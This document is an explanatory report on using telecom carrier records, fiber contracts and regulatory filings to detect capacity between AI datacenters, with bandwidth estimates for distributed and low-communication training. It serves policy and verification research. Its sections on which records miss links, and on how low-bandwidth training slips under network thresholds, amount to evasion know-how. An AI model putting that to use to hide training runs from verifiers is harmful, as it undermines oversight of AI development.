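# Telecom carrier records and regulatory filings as evidence of capacity between AI datacenters

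## Links between AI sites and the records they leave

An inter-site link is a fiber-optic connection between two AI datacenters. AI companies use these links to make computers in different places work on one job, especially training a single large model. Telecom carriers own much of the fiber, and laying, selling and running it creates records such as permits, contracts, maps, reports to regulators and accounting entries. An outsider may be able to use these records to work out which sites a cable joins and how much data can pass between them.

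In the best-known example, a dedicated fiber network connects Microsoft's Fairwater datacenters in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are roughly 700 miles and five states apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. Microsoft says in *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that the supply of land and power made it necessary to spread the work over several places. Smaller firms link datacenters over shorter distances. Lagonsin (2026) reported in *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* that WhiteFiber, a North American provider of AI computing, sells two datacenters 83 kilometers apart as one cluster.

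### Why a cap on single sites leads to the links

If an agreement capped every AI site at one gigawatt of power, a design in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* would comply. Epoch, a research institute, picked 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, placed a hypothetical datacenter beside each, and connected them with 4,800 kilometers of fiber. Together the sites would draw ten gigawatts and train one model. The network would cost about $410 million, compared with about $90 billion for building the datacenters, so the cap would add less than one percent to construction costs and would hardly limit the training run.

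This design is hypothetical, and Epoch concedes that these plants would probably not supply that much power. It also expects companies to prefer single large campuses while they can get them, because a spread-out cluster has more points of failure, is harder to schedule and needs permits in many jurisdictions. But that preference assumes there is no cap. Once large campuses are illegal, the alternative to linking sites is a smaller training run, and these inconveniences look minor by comparison.

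The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the total bandwidth between separate machines exceeds 25 gigabits per second, or if their owner networks them to perform workloads together. A single long-distance channel of 400 gigabits per second has sixteen times that bandwidth. To apply such a rule, an inspector would need to know what network links run between the buildings.

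A rival approach is to count chips instead of monitoring sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024) favor this approach in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, partly because training across sites lets many datacenters act as one. A complete register of chips would make link evidence much less important, but it would not show which chips work together. Scher and Thiergart also view limits on the bandwidth in and out of a group of chips favorably.

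The lack of a high-capacity link between two sites does not prove that they work separately. Low-communication training, in which sites work alone for many steps between exchanges, needs far less capacity than synchronous training, in which all sites exchange updates at every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* concludes that training over ordinary internet connections is technically feasible at frontier scale, but that nobody is likely to gather frontier amounts of computing power that way this decade. Where a high-capacity link does exist, it shows only that the sites could work together.

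### What a fiber link consists of

A fiber cable holds many strands of glass. Two strands, one for each direction, make a fiber pair, the usual unit in which companies sell and count long-distance fiber. Equipment at each end sends light at many slightly different wavelengths down the same pair, each carrying its own stream of data. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2024) describes a system with 152 wavelengths. At 800 gigabits per second each, one pair would carry 121.6 terabits per second. Typical installations at the time were meant to carry 20 to 60 terabits per second.

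Operators often start with a few wavelengths and add more as demand grows. A link's lit capacity, the bits per second its installed equipment can carry now, can therefore be lower than its potential capacity, the bits per second the same fiber could carry if fully equipped. Reaching the potential capacity requires new equipment at the ends of the fiber, and perhaps along the route, but doesn't require digging a new trench.

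Light fades with distance, so a long route needs an amplifier every 60 to 100 kilometers, and each amplifier needs housing and power. On routes shorter than about 50 kilometers, the largest cloud companies, or hyperscalers, can plug suitable transceivers into the network switches inside their datacenters and avoid most telecom equipment. Short links are therefore harder to detect from outside.

Most of the cost of a land cable comes from permits and digging. Patel and colleagues estimate that 1,000 fiber pairs between Phoenix and Dallas would cost only slightly more than 200. Companies therefore lay hundreds or thousands of pairs in metropolitan areas and leave many idle, so the number of strands in a trench is weak evidence of the capacity of any one customer's link.

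Published mileages need the same care. A route mile is a mile of cable path, and fiber miles are route miles multiplied by the number of strands. In April 2026 the carrier Zayo announced 8,000 route miles of construction, totaling more than 15 million fiber miles, or an average of nearly 1,900 strands per route mile. Only 3,000 of the route miles were new routes. The rest were "overbuilds", additional fiber along corridors that Zayo already served. In a later release, Zayo wrote of "more than 8,000 miles of new long-haul fiber", which could be misread as 8,000 miles of new routes.

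Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) reports over 120,000 new fiber miles across the United States in a year. That is enough fiber for 64 miles of cable at Zayo's average strand density, or 10,000 miles of twelve-strand cable. Without a strand count, readers can infer almost nothing from the total about the capacity between Wisconsin and Atlanta.

### How a datacenter owner obtains a link

A datacenter owner can build its own cable. Patel and colleagues say hyperscalers prefer to do this, dealing directly with construction firms and equipment makers and leaving out the carriers. AI developers have started doing the same. Mauldin (2026), in *Connecting the AI Revolution*, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic are both building private networks between their important datacenters. There may be no carrier to ask about such a cable, and its owner holds nearly all the information about it.

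An AI company can lease dark fiber, which is fiber without transmission equipment, from a carrier. The company attaches its own equipment and decides how much the fiber carries. Verizon agreed in July 2026 to supply Google with dark fiber between Google's datacenters, according to Asianet Newsable's *Verizon Strikes Fiber Deal With Google Worth Over $1B*. A carrier that leases out dark fiber knows which strands it handed over and where they end, but it doesn't need to know how much capacity the customer's equipment provides.

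An indefeasible right of use (IRU) is a long-term contractual right to use particular fibers or capacity without owning them, often for about 20 years. What the fiber is used for can change completely over that time, as it can with fiber that a company owns. Microsoft built its AI network partly from cables it had acquired years earlier for other purposes.

In a wavelength service, the carrier operates the fiber and sells one optical channel of fixed speed, so it knows exactly how much capacity is lit and bills for it. These services suit modest needs. WhiteFiber's link carries 136 terabits per second, according to *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026), a page by WhiteFiber's storage supplier, WEKA. A customer would need 340 channels of 400 gigabits per second to match it.

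Finally, a local carrier can build and run a dedicated network to the customer's design and sell it as a service, known in the trade as a managed optical fiber network. Sant'Anna, who works for the equipment maker Ciena, attributes growing interest in these networks to haste, business priorities and regulatory constraints on building. Ciena helps to arrange these deals, so his enthusiasm deserves some skepticism, but the regulatory reason is plausible because a foreign company may find it easier to hire a licensed carrier than to become one. How much the carrier knows about the network's use depends on who controls the equipment, and Sant'Anna notes that hyperscalers are particular about that.

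Real links mix these forms. An owner may dig the last few miles to its own building and lease the long stretch in between. Public statements often don't specify the form. Casper (2026), in *Zayo, Nvidia Team Up to Expand Fiber for AI Traffic*, reported that Nvidia will have "significant access to capacity" on Zayo's new routes while Zayo owns and operates the network. That wording could describe either strands or wavelengths.

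### One link from planning to use

In February 2026 Light Source Communications, an American dark-fiber company, announced a 500-mile route between St. Louis and Tulsa (Tulsa Today, *Connecting St. Louis and Tulsa*, 2026). The route is a convenient case to follow because it is dark fiber with one large tenant.

Before laying a cable, the builder needs permission to dig from whoever controls the ground, such as highway departments, railways, towns, and private landowners. Each keeps a file on its own stretch of the route. Where the law requires a license to sell telecom capacity, the regulator also has a record of that license, though it may cover the whole company and not mention the cable.

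A carrier often signs a contract with its main customer before digging the trench, because the customer's commitment helps to justify the construction. Light Source had its "hyperscale tenant" in February 2026 and expected to finish construction by the third quarter of 2027. A dark-fiber contract normally includes the endpoints, the number of strands and the term. The carrier and the tenant each hold a copy and normally keep it confidential.

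The carrier's engineers draw a detailed route map during construction. It shows where the cable actually lies, where crews spliced it and which strands serve which customer, so that a repair team can find a break. The carrier keeps this map to itself. The map on a carrier's website is made for sales and shows far less.

Next the tenant installs its equipment and lights the fiber. This step produces the only direct record of lit capacity. On dark fiber, that record sits in the tenant's own inventory and network-management software, and neither the carrier nor the regulator routinely receives a copy.

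Once the route is in service, the carrier includes it in any returns it must file with the regulator, often as part of a total for an area or the whole company. The carrier records the tenant's payments as revenue, and the tenant records them as a cost or an asset. Investors see some of this information. Verizon's chief executive, for example, said on an earnings call that the Google contract was worth more than $1 billion.

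### The six facts

A verifier, meaning anyone who has to check whether two sites stay within an agreement, wants six facts about a link.

The endpoints must be specific buildings, not just cities, because a carrier's line may stop at an exchange across town. The route is the path of the cable. It determines the delay, and an inspector can use it to work out where to look for amplifiers and which authorities issued permits. The number of fibers limits the link's potential capacity, while lit capacity is what the link can carry today. The user is whoever runs computing jobs across the link, and may be a tenant of the company that signed for the fiber. The date must be the date of use, because a contract can be signed years before the first traffic and the link can be upgraded afterward.

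Companies publish some of this voluntarily, usually to attract customers or investors. The table compares four announcements on the six facts. A dash means the announcement omitted that fact.

| Fact | WhiteFiber | St. Louis–Tulsa | Microsoft Fairwater | Verizon–Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoints | Two datacenters of the operator QTS | Unnamed datacenters in both cities | Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta | Unnamed Google datacenters |
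| Route | 83 km | 500 miles, eight amplifier sites | About 700 miles apart | – |
| Number of fibers | 12 strands | – | Only a total in fiber miles | – |
| Lit capacity | 136 Tbps | Not yet in use | – | – |
| User | WhiteFiber and its customers | "Hyperscale tenant" | Microsoft, OpenAI and others | Google |
| Date | Announced July 2026, on sale October 2026 | Due by third quarter of 2027 | Atlanta site in operation since October 2025 | Announced July 2026 |

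Lagonsin puts WhiteFiber's datacenters 83 kilometers apart, while WEKA reports 83 kilometers of fiber between them. Cables seldom run straight, so the fiber should be longer than the distance between the sites. WEKA also reports a round-trip delay of 0.9 milliseconds. Light takes about five microseconds to travel one kilometer of fiber, so the cable can be at most 90 kilometers long. The 83 kilometers is more likely the length of the fiber, and the buildings are probably somewhat closer together.

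The link's twelve strands make six pairs, and if the 136 terabits counts one direction, each pair carries about 23. With the 152-wavelength system that Patel and colleagues describe, the same six pairs could carry about 730 terabits, more than five times as much. A verifier who knew only the fiber count would overstate the link's present capacity by that factor, and one who knew only the lit capacity would not know how much the owner could add without laying new fiber. Telecompaper's *DriveNets partners WhiteFiber to deploy logical AI supercluster* covered the link in July, months before the product went on sale, so records could give either date as the link's start.

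WhiteFiber published its figures because it had a product to sell. A company with something to hide would publish nothing, leaving the verifier with the carrier's records. Carriers keep those for billing, maintenance and regulation. These uses require knowing who pays, where the cable lies and perhaps how much competition there is in a region, but they give nobody a reason to record whether the traffic is model training, video or backup copies. Network specialists lack this information too. Mauldin's firm, TeleGeography, tracks international bandwidth and attributes 75 percent of what was in use in 2025 to a category that includes hyperscalers, cloud providers and AI companies. Mauldin writes that it is not possible to separate out how much of it serves AI.

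## How much capacity to look for

A verifier can't judge a fiber count or a bandwidth figure without knowing how much data training sends between sites. The simplest way to split a training run is data parallelism. Every site holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of each batch of training text. From that share it calculates a gradient, a list with one number for each of the model's parameters, showing how that parameter should change. The sites then exchange and combine their gradients, update their copies and begin the next batch. The list is as long as the model, so a rough formula is:

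*capacity needed ≈ parameters × bits per parameter ÷ time allowed for the exchange*

With more than two sites, the data usually travel around a ring. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the requirement by 2(n−1)/n for n sites. The factor is 1 for two sites and 1.75 for eight, and it stays below 2 for any number of sites. Epoch AI sends data around the ring in both directions at once, so each direction carries about one copy of the model. A verifier making a rough estimate can leave the factor out, because the time allowed is a much larger source of uncertainty.

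### Checking the formula on a ten-gigawatt design

Epoch AI's 2025 design for training a hypothetical model of 72 trillion parameters uses 23 sites, 4,800 kilometers of fiber and ten gigawatts of power. The model would be 36 times the size of Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest model whose training details Epoch knew at the time. At 16 bits per parameter, its gradient comes to 1.15 petabits (a petabit is 1,000 terabits, or a million gigabits). The design provides 6 petabits per second between neighboring sites, so sending the gradient takes about 0.19 seconds. Light needs another 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 kilometers of fiber, for a total of about 0.22 seconds.

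The exchange has to be this fast because Epoch wants the run to finish in 100 days. The run makes about 1.8 million updates, which leaves roughly five seconds for each. Epoch allows the exchange to add at most 5 percent to that time, or a quarter of a second, and assumes the chips sit idle during the exchange. It calls this assumption pessimistic, since part of the exchange can happen while the chips are still computing.

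A simulation by Douillard and colleagues suggests how pessimistic it is. They modeled ordinary data-parallel training of a 5-billion-parameter model at eight datacenters, with one second of computing per step. The sites needed 198 gigabits per second to keep the chips busy 95 percent of the time. Each exchange is 140 gigabits with the ring factor and takes 0.71 seconds at that speed, so most of it must overlap with the computing. If Epoch's run could overlap to the same degree, the exchange would have about 3.5 seconds instead of 0.25, and about 325 terabits per second would be enough. Without overlap, a developer who accepted a 200-day run would need about 230 terabits per second.

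Petabit capacity is therefore ample for a very large future model. A verifier who looked only for petabit links would miss slower links that could support the same run. Smaller models need even less capacity. Exchanging 2 trillion parameters in a quarter of a second takes 128 terabits per second, and WhiteFiber's 83-kilometer link already carries 136 terabits per second.

Extra capacity doesn't shorten the time data takes to travel between sites. That delay matters little in Epoch's design, where 24 milliseconds is half a percent of a step. But *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026), a simulation study from the fiber maker Corning, finds that the delay over tens to hundreds of kilometers can significantly reduce how well chips are used. The two results are compatible because the same delay takes up a larger share of a shorter step, and a program that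 waits for several round trips per step is delayed each time.

### From fiber pairs and wavelengths to bits per second

The capacity in a wavelength record is the number of channels multiplied by their speed. A fiber pair has no fixed capacity, so Epoch AI assumes 64 channels of 800 gigabits per second, or 51.2 terabits per second per pair. At that rate, six petabits per second requires 117 pairs, which Epoch rounds to 120. Its cost estimate assumes a cable of 288 strands, or 144 pairs, so one cable is enough. The 120 pairs are about an eighth of the average per route in Zayo's announced construction. At the same rate per pair, 325 terabits per second requires seven pairs, and 128 terabits per second requires three.

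The capacity of real fiber pairs varies widely around Epoch's figure. Typical installations in 2024 were designed to carry 20 to 60 terabits per second per pair, and at those rates Epoch's link would need 100 to 300 pairs. With the 152-wavelength system described in the previous section, it would need 50. Each of WhiteFiber's pairs carries an estimated 23 terabits per second.

Distance lowers the capacity of a fiber pair because every amplifier along the route adds noise. The equipment then has to encode fewer bits in each pulse of light so that the receiver can still tell the pulses apart. If a long route forced Epoch's channels down from 800 to 400 gigabits per second, the link would need about 235 pairs. The relevant distance is between points where equipment regenerates the signal, meaning it receives the signal and sends it out afresh. Epoch's sites average about 210 kilometers apart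 around the ring, and each one regenerates the signal, so the network's total length hardly affects the channel speed. A signal between Microsoft's Fairwater sites has to travel more than 1,100 kilometers, unless Microsoft regenerates it on the way.

A verifier who knows only the number of fiber pairs should assume a range of capacities, perhaps 20 to 120 terabits per second per pair, and narrow it once the equipment and route are known.

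Often the verifier knows the capacity and wants to know what it would allow, and the formula works for that too. The table gives the time to send a whole model once at 16 bits per parameter, excluding travel time.

| Link | Capacity | 1 trillion parameters | 72 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth limit in the draft treaty | 25 Gbps | 11 minutes | 13 hours |
| One common wavelength | 400 Gbps | 40 seconds | 48 minutes |
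| One pair, equipped as Epoch assumes | 51.2 Tbps | 0.3 seconds | 23 seconds |
| WhiteFiber's link | 136 Tbps | 0.1 seconds | 8.5 seconds |
| Link in Epoch's design | 6 Pbps | 0.003 seconds | 0.19 seconds |

The capacity a verifier should look for depends on how often the sites need to exchange parameters. Exchanging a trillion parameters in 60 seconds takes 267 gigabits per second, which one 400-gigabit wavelength can carry. A 60-second exchange would be far too slow if the sites had to exchange after every five-second step. If they trained independently for ten minutes between exchanges, the exchanges would add a tenth to the training time, or nothing if they ran in the background.

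### Training methods that need less

DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication) is a 2023 training method in which each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps and then sends the accumulated change in its parameters. According to Epoch AI, the original experiments went up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in performance, which cut average traffic 500-fold. But in each exchange, every site still has to send an update the size of the whole model.

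Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind and Google Research published in April 2026, spreads that load out. It divides the model into 24 fragments and exchanges one at each step, allowing two steps for the fragment to go out and come back. A central program merges the fragments that have arrived without waiting for slow or broken sites.

For the 5-billion-parameter model at eight datacenters, the formula gives a requirement of about 2.9 gigabits per second. The simulation by Douillard and colleagues gives 3.3, or 0.84 if the sites round each number to 4 bits. Conventional training needed 198. In tests on a 2-billion-parameter model, rounding to 4 bits raised the loss, the usual measure of prediction error, by only 0.09 percent, but rounding to 2 bits raised it by 32 percent.

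Google also ran a test on real connections, training a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States on 2 to 5 gigabits per second (Douillard 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo*). The paper describes that bandwidth as roughly achievable over existing internet connections between datacenters. Conventional training without extra bandwidth was at least ten times slower, but the paper calls this comparison somewhat contrived, because a serious large-scale effort would have reserved more bandwidth in advance.

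It's less clear how much these methods reduce model quality. Models of up to 9 billion parameters trained with Decoupled DiLoCo at eight sites did about as well on benchmarks as conventionally trained ones. Epoch AI estimates from earlier DiLoCo experiments that training at eight sites instead of one is equivalent to losing a third of the computing power, and that the loss grows with the number of sites. Decoupled DiLoCo may have fixed this, but nobody has published a test near frontier scale. If it worked for Epoch's 72-trillion-parameter model, with 4-bit numbers and five-second steps, the link would need about 1.2 terabits per second, or three wavelengths instead of 120 fiber pairs. The 12-billion-parameter test was 6,000 times smaller, so a verifier should treat the 1.2-terabit figure as a possibility to guard against, not an established requirement.

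*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run that used even less network capacity. Up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet. They computed for 20 minutes and then exchanged updates, which took 70 seconds on average. They compressed the updates more than 146-fold by sending only the largest changes, heavily rounded. The finished model scored 67.1 percent on a broad knowledge test, against 65.6 percent for Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained in a conventional cluster. It scored slightly below Llama 2 70B on several other tests.

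The stated connection speeds should be read with some caution. Lidin and colleagues assume caps of 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. Based on their compression settings, each update should be about 16 gigabits, which would take more than two minutes to upload at the cap. Downloading the updates of 19 other participants would take ten minutes. Either some of the transfer happened outside the 70 seconds or the connections were faster than the caps. Fitting the downloads into 70 seconds would require about 4.3 gigabits per second. Spreading them over the whole 20-minute round would require only about 250 megabits per second, so ordinary broadband could be enough with a different schedule.

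Home connections are slower still. Epoch AI puts typical consumer upload speeds at 60 megabits per second. At that speed, conventional data parallelism could synchronize a model of at most 600 million parameters within ten minutes.

Pretraining also demands more capacity between sites than the reinforcement learning that follows it, which developers use to improve a model's reasoning. Most of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into generating attempts at problems. A site that generates attempts sends back text and can work with a copy of the model that is a few training steps old. Epoch AI describes INTELLECT-2, in which more than 800 machines generated attempts for a 32-billion-parameter model. Sending a site a new copy of a trillion-parameter model every ten minutes, at 16 bits per parameter, takes about 27 gigabits per second. As more of the computing moves into reinforcement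 learning, link capacity becomes a poorer guide to how much the sites contribute to the same model.

Epoch doubts that volunteers and small firms pooling their hardware over the internet will reach frontier scale this decade. A company with ten permitted one-gigawatt sites, by contrast, already has the chips and would only need a training method that works well enough over its existing connections.

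### Network speed as a legal threshold

Some rules use network speed to define which computing clusters they cover. US executive order 14110 of 2023 required reports on large clusters with "networking of over 100 Gbit/s", according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2024). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a proposed rule to carry out the order, raised the threshold to 300 Gbit/s. The proposed definition, quoted in Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*, also required a theoretical maximum of more than 10^20 operations per second. Companies would have had to notify the Bureau every quarter. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

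The proposed definition refers to "data center networking", and it's unclear whether that would have included a carrier's long-distance channel. If so, a single 400-gigabit wavelength would have exceeded the threshold of 300 gigabits per second. A link at the threshold can carry a trillion 16-bit parameters in 53 seconds, so links too slow to be covered could still be quite useful for low-communication training. Google's 12-billion-parameter test used at most a sixtieth of that speed. That is also below the draft treaty's 25-gigabit limit, although the treaty has a separate criterion for machines that their owner networks to work together.

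Lowering the threshold to 2 gigabits per second would catch Google's test, but also a great many datacenters that have nothing to do with training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a warning by Ramiah and colleagues that limits on networking are "increasingly questionable", because developers can now distribute large-scale training with a hundredth of the interconnect bandwidth. The simulated drop from 198 to 0.84 gigabits per second is even larger. A speed threshold can still identify sites equipped for synchronous training, but a site below it may be taking part in a joint run.

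### Which records could single out a link

The table groups links by the capacity that different kinds of training need, and lists the carrier records most likely to identify a link in each range.

| Range | Training it could support | In carrier units | Records that could single out the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petabits per second, down to about 100 terabits | An exchange after every step, for models of roughly 2 to 72 trillion parameters | About 120 pairs, down to two or three | Dark-fiber contracts and IRUs that give strands and endpoints; permits and construction maps for a new cable |
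| Hundreds of gigabits per second | An exchange of a trillion parameters in about a minute | One or two wavelengths | Wavelength contracts, bills and the carrier's list of circuits; on dark fiber, only the customer's equipment records show the speed |
| Ordinary broadband, up to a few gigabits per second | Low-communication training, so far shown for models of 12 and 72 billion parameters | An internet connection at each site | None: a record of internet access gives the speed of one site's connection but not the sites it exchanges data with |

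At the top of the first range, size alone makes a link conspicuous. MAREA, a transatlantic cable, has a capacity of 200 terabits per second, a thirtieth of what Epoch AI provides for between two neighboring sites. Few customers other than AI companies would have a reason to light 120 fiber pairs between the same two buildings, but an owner may hold that many and leave most of them dark. At the bottom of the range, the number of pairs no longer helps, since two or three could also serve a cloud company's ordinary traffic. The verifier has to start from the endpoints instead, listing the known AI sites and checking which carriers have fiber at more than one of them.

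Wavelengths are harder to find this way, because 400 gigabits per second is a standard product. A carrier's circuit list may contain many of these channels between two cities, and the speed doesn't show whether a channel carries training traffic or backup copies. The endpoints therefore matter even more, provided the list gives the actual buildings. The billing record is still useful because it shows when the customer started paying for the channel.

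In the lowest range, the data cross the public internet, so there is no dedicated link to find and an inspector would have to examine the traffic itself. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests asking internet providers to look for suspicious transfer patterns, but concedes that competent adversaries might get around this. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) recommends countermeasures that don't require inspecting traffic, including whistleblowing, chip tracking and forensic accounting.

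## License and authorization filings

Regulators publish most of their license files, so a verifier can read them without anyone's cooperation. In liberalized markets, however, a carrier needs permission to operate, which often covers a whole country, but rarely needs separate permission for an individual land cable.

### Domestic lines in the United States

In the US, Section 214 of the Communications Act of 1934 requires a carrier to get authority from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the federal telecom regulator, before it builds, acquires or operates certain interstate or foreign lines. But the FCC has long used blanket authority to make it easier for carriers to enter the domestic market, according to Mondaq's *FCC Finalizes Broad Foreign Adversary Control Reporting Rules for FCC Regulatees*.

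Section 63.01 of the FCC's rules, *Authority for all domestic common carriers*, gives blanket authority to "any party that would be a domestic interstate communications common carrier". Such a company may serve any domestic point and build or operate any domestic transmission line. It must have permission for any radio frequencies it uses, but a fiber link uses none. The rule dates from 1999 and was still in force in April 2025. Carriers don't apply for this authority, so there are no applications to examine.

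A carrier must comply with the FCC's environmental rules before any line construction that may significantly affect the environment. This condition could produce an environmental assessment for a particular route. The assessment would describe where the work takes place, but it would not need to include the number of fiber strands or the customer.

Light Source can lay 500 miles of cable across a state border on its planned route between St. Louis and Tulsa without applying to the FCC for the route. If the company is a common carrier, the blanket authority already covers the line, and if it isn't, section 214 doesn't apply.

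### Private networks and dark fiber

Section 214 binds only common carriers, meaning companies that offer telecommunications to the public. A company that runs fiber between its own datacenters solely for its own use isn't a common carrier, so it doesn't need section 214 authority. Microsoft probably doesn't need it for the parts of the Fairwater network that it owns. OpenAI also uses the Fairwater sites, but a customer who buys computing isn't obviously buying transmission, even if the job runs in two states.

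Dark fiber is harder to classify. US courts ask whether a company holds itself out to serve everyone, or decides case by case whom to serve and on what terms. In *Southwestern Bell v. FCC* (1994), a federal appeals court rejected an FCC order that treated the dark fiber of four telephone companies as common carriage, because the FCC had not shown that they offered it to everyone. A contract negotiated with a single hyperscaler looks even more like a private deal.

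A company can hold carrier authority and also sell dark fiber, as Zayo does, so its authority doesn't determine the legal status of any one contract. In either case, the FCC receives no application for the individual link, so a verifier has none to check.

### International links

A carrier must apply for authority to provide international service, but that authority can be very broad. Zayo Group holds a "global" authorization for both its own facilities and resold capacity, according to a public notice by the FCC (2026). The authorization, which the FCC granted in 2009, isn't tied to a route, so a new fiber link from an American datacenter to one in Canada wouldn't necessarily lead to a new application.

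Submarine cables are the main exception. Under the Cable Landing License Act of 1921, anyone, including a private owner, who lands a cable connecting the United States with a foreign country needs a license for that cable. FCC rules have long required applicants to describe the cable and its capacity. The license for JUPITER, a Pacific cable, lists landing stations at two places in Japan, two in the United States and one in the Philippines.

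Even a submarine cable application does not describe a complete link between datacenters. The cable comes ashore at a landing station, but the datacenter may be hundreds of kilometers inland, and the land stretch falls under the domestic rules. The application also normally lists the cable's design capacity, which is its potential capacity rather than its lit capacity.

### New owners and state certificates

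Carriers rarely need to file an application for a new line, but they need approval before they transfer assets or corporate control, as the FCC's *Applications for Transfer of Control in Mergers and Acquisitions* explains. When a deal involves both domestic and international authority, the applicants file the international form and attach seven further items, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Filing procedures for domestic transfer of control applications*. These items cover the transaction, each party's service areas and services, the case for fast processing, related applications, any imminent business failure, any waivers and the public interest, but they don't require routes, strand counts or customer names.

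The FCC adopted *Protecting Our Communications Networks by Promoting Transparency Regarding Foreign Adversary Control* (2026) in January. Under it, companies with domestic section 214 authority or a submarine cable license have to attest whether they are under foreign adversary control, according to Simpson Thacher's *The FCC Adopted Two New Orders That Update Foreign Investment Oversight Rules* (2026). The attestations should help a verifier establish who controls a carrier, but they don't cover a private network whose owner holds no FCC approval.

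States issue their own certificates for service within their borders. As is typical, Pennsylvania certifies the company rather than the cable. In May 2025 Crown Castle, which was selling its fiber business to Zayo, applied for a certificate for Fiber AssetCo, the new company that would hold the fiber. The state granted it ten weeks later. DigitalBridge's *Joint Application for Approval of a General Rule Transaction* (2026) describes the certificate as authority to operate as a "competitive access provider", a carrier that competes with the local telephone company to sell connections.

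### A transfer application, checked for the six facts

In December 2025 the Japanese technology investor SoftBank agreed to buy DigitalBridge, an investment firm that jointly controls Zayo with the Swedish firm EQT. The deal would change who controls Zayo's licenses, so the companies applied to the FCC and to twelve state commissions. In Georgia, DigitalBridge and its partners filed a joint notification instead (DigitalBridge, 2026). The FCC application, dated March 5, 2026, is an exhibit in DigitalBridge's *Public Responses to Staff Inquiries* (2026), a set of answers to questions from Pennsylvania's regulator.

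The application is a good test because Zayo is one of the largest American fiber carriers and sells to hyperscalers. For each of the six facts, the table lists what the application's main text contains.

| Fact | What the application contains |
|---|---|
| Endpoints | None on land; landing stations for JUPITER, in which a SoftBank company owns about 10 percent |
| Route | None on land; only the states in which each Zayo company may operate |
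| Number of fibers | None |
| Lit capacity | None |
| User | Types of customer, such as content companies and government agencies, but no names |
| Date | Dates of authorizations and of the sale, but none for a domestic link |

The application, by contrast, is very detailed about ownership. DigitalBridge and EQT each hold about 45.2 percent of Zayo, Fidelity holds about 7.6 percent, and current and former managers hold the remaining 1.8 percent. The application explains who nominates the thirteen members of the controlling board and who breaks a tie. An exhibit shows each holding company in the chain.

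Access to the confidential version would not help a verifier much. In the Pennsylvania answers, the companies blacked out revenue, customer counts and the locations of offices where employees work, and they described Zayo's service area only as statewide. A verifier with the sealed copy would learn how many customers Zayo has in Pennsylvania, but not which buildings it connects for them.

The FCC reviewed the application quickly. Its *Domestic Section 214 Application Filed for the Transfer of Control of Zayo* (2026) opened the comment period on June 25 and allowed two weeks for first comments. According to the FCC's *Notice of Domestic Section 214 Application Granted Subject to Condition* (2026), the approval took effect on July 26 and requires the applicants to comply with a national-security agreement of May 22, 2026. A 2020 agreement had already placed Zayo's operations under continuing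 federal oversight. Government agencies may therefore hold network details missing from the public file, but their security reviews are confidential.

Other transfer filings sometimes contain network figures that are of limited use for estimating capacity between datacenters. An FCC (2020) notice about the carrier Everstream gives "more than 10,000 route miles" and datacenter connectivity at 100 gigabits per second. The mileage is a total for the whole network. The speed is probably that of a service Everstream sold, and a customer could have bought any number of these connections.

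Crown Castle's *Joint Application for Approval of a General Rule Transaction* lists about 90,000 route miles of fiber being sold to Zayo and mentions hyperscalers and datacenters as Zayo customers. Converge Digest gives about 224,000 route miles for Zayo's whole North American network after that purchase, and also lists 32 million fiber miles. If both figures cover the same network, the average is 143 strands per route mile. Zayo's construction program announced in 2026 averages nearly 1,900 strands per route mile, so the network average would be a very poor estimate for a new route.

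The filings are more useful for identifying whom to ask. DigitalBridge's Pennsylvania application lists seven former companies that Zayo has absorbed, including AboveNet and 360networks. A verifier who searched only for "Zayo" would miss any old permit or IRU still under one of those names. The answers to Pennsylvania's regulator also list fifteen competitors in the state, any of which might own fiber at a site of interest.

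License and authorization filings also give early notice of changes in ownership. Crown Castle filed its application in May 2025, and Zayo completed the purchase on May 1, 2026, as Mackie (2026) reported in *Zayo Completes Crown Castle Fiber Acquisition*. Occasionally a filing accidentally shows where a cable runs. For example, Crown Castle's list of past legal troubles includes a settlement over petroleum that seeped through its fiber conduit in Fallston, Maryland.

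Ownership information has gaps too. SoftBank stated that it often does not know which FCC authorizations its subsidiaries and affiliates hold, and that it relied on a best-efforts search of the FCC's records. An outsider who searches by the parent company's name is therefore likely to miss some authorizations.

### The European Union

The European Electronic Communications Code, a 2018 directive, replaces individual licenses with a general authorization. A member state may require a company to notify the regulator before the company starts operating, but can't make it wait for a decision. Under Article 12, the notification may be required to include only the company's name, legal form and registration number, address, website and contact person, a short description of the network or service, the member states concerned and an estimated starting date.

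A company could mention a link between two datacenters in the short description, but "fiber network for business customers" would also be acceptable. The starting date is for the company's activity, so a carrier that notified in 2010 may have built most of its routes since then.

A cloud company's duty to notify the regulator of its own network depends largely on whether the network is public. The European Electronic Communications Code defines a public network as one used wholly or mainly for electronic communications services available to the public. Germany requires commercial operators of public networks to notify the regulator, so a company that only connects its own datacenters there would normally have nothing to file. If it began selling spare capacity to the public, it would probably have to notify, but it still wouldn't need to report the capacity it kept for itself.

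BEREC, the body through which the EU's national telecom regulators cooperate, examined this shift toward private infrastructure in a 2024 report on large content and application providers. The report covers their investments in submarine cables and content delivery networks, which store copies of popular material close to users. It is a market study and doesn't provide a register of links.

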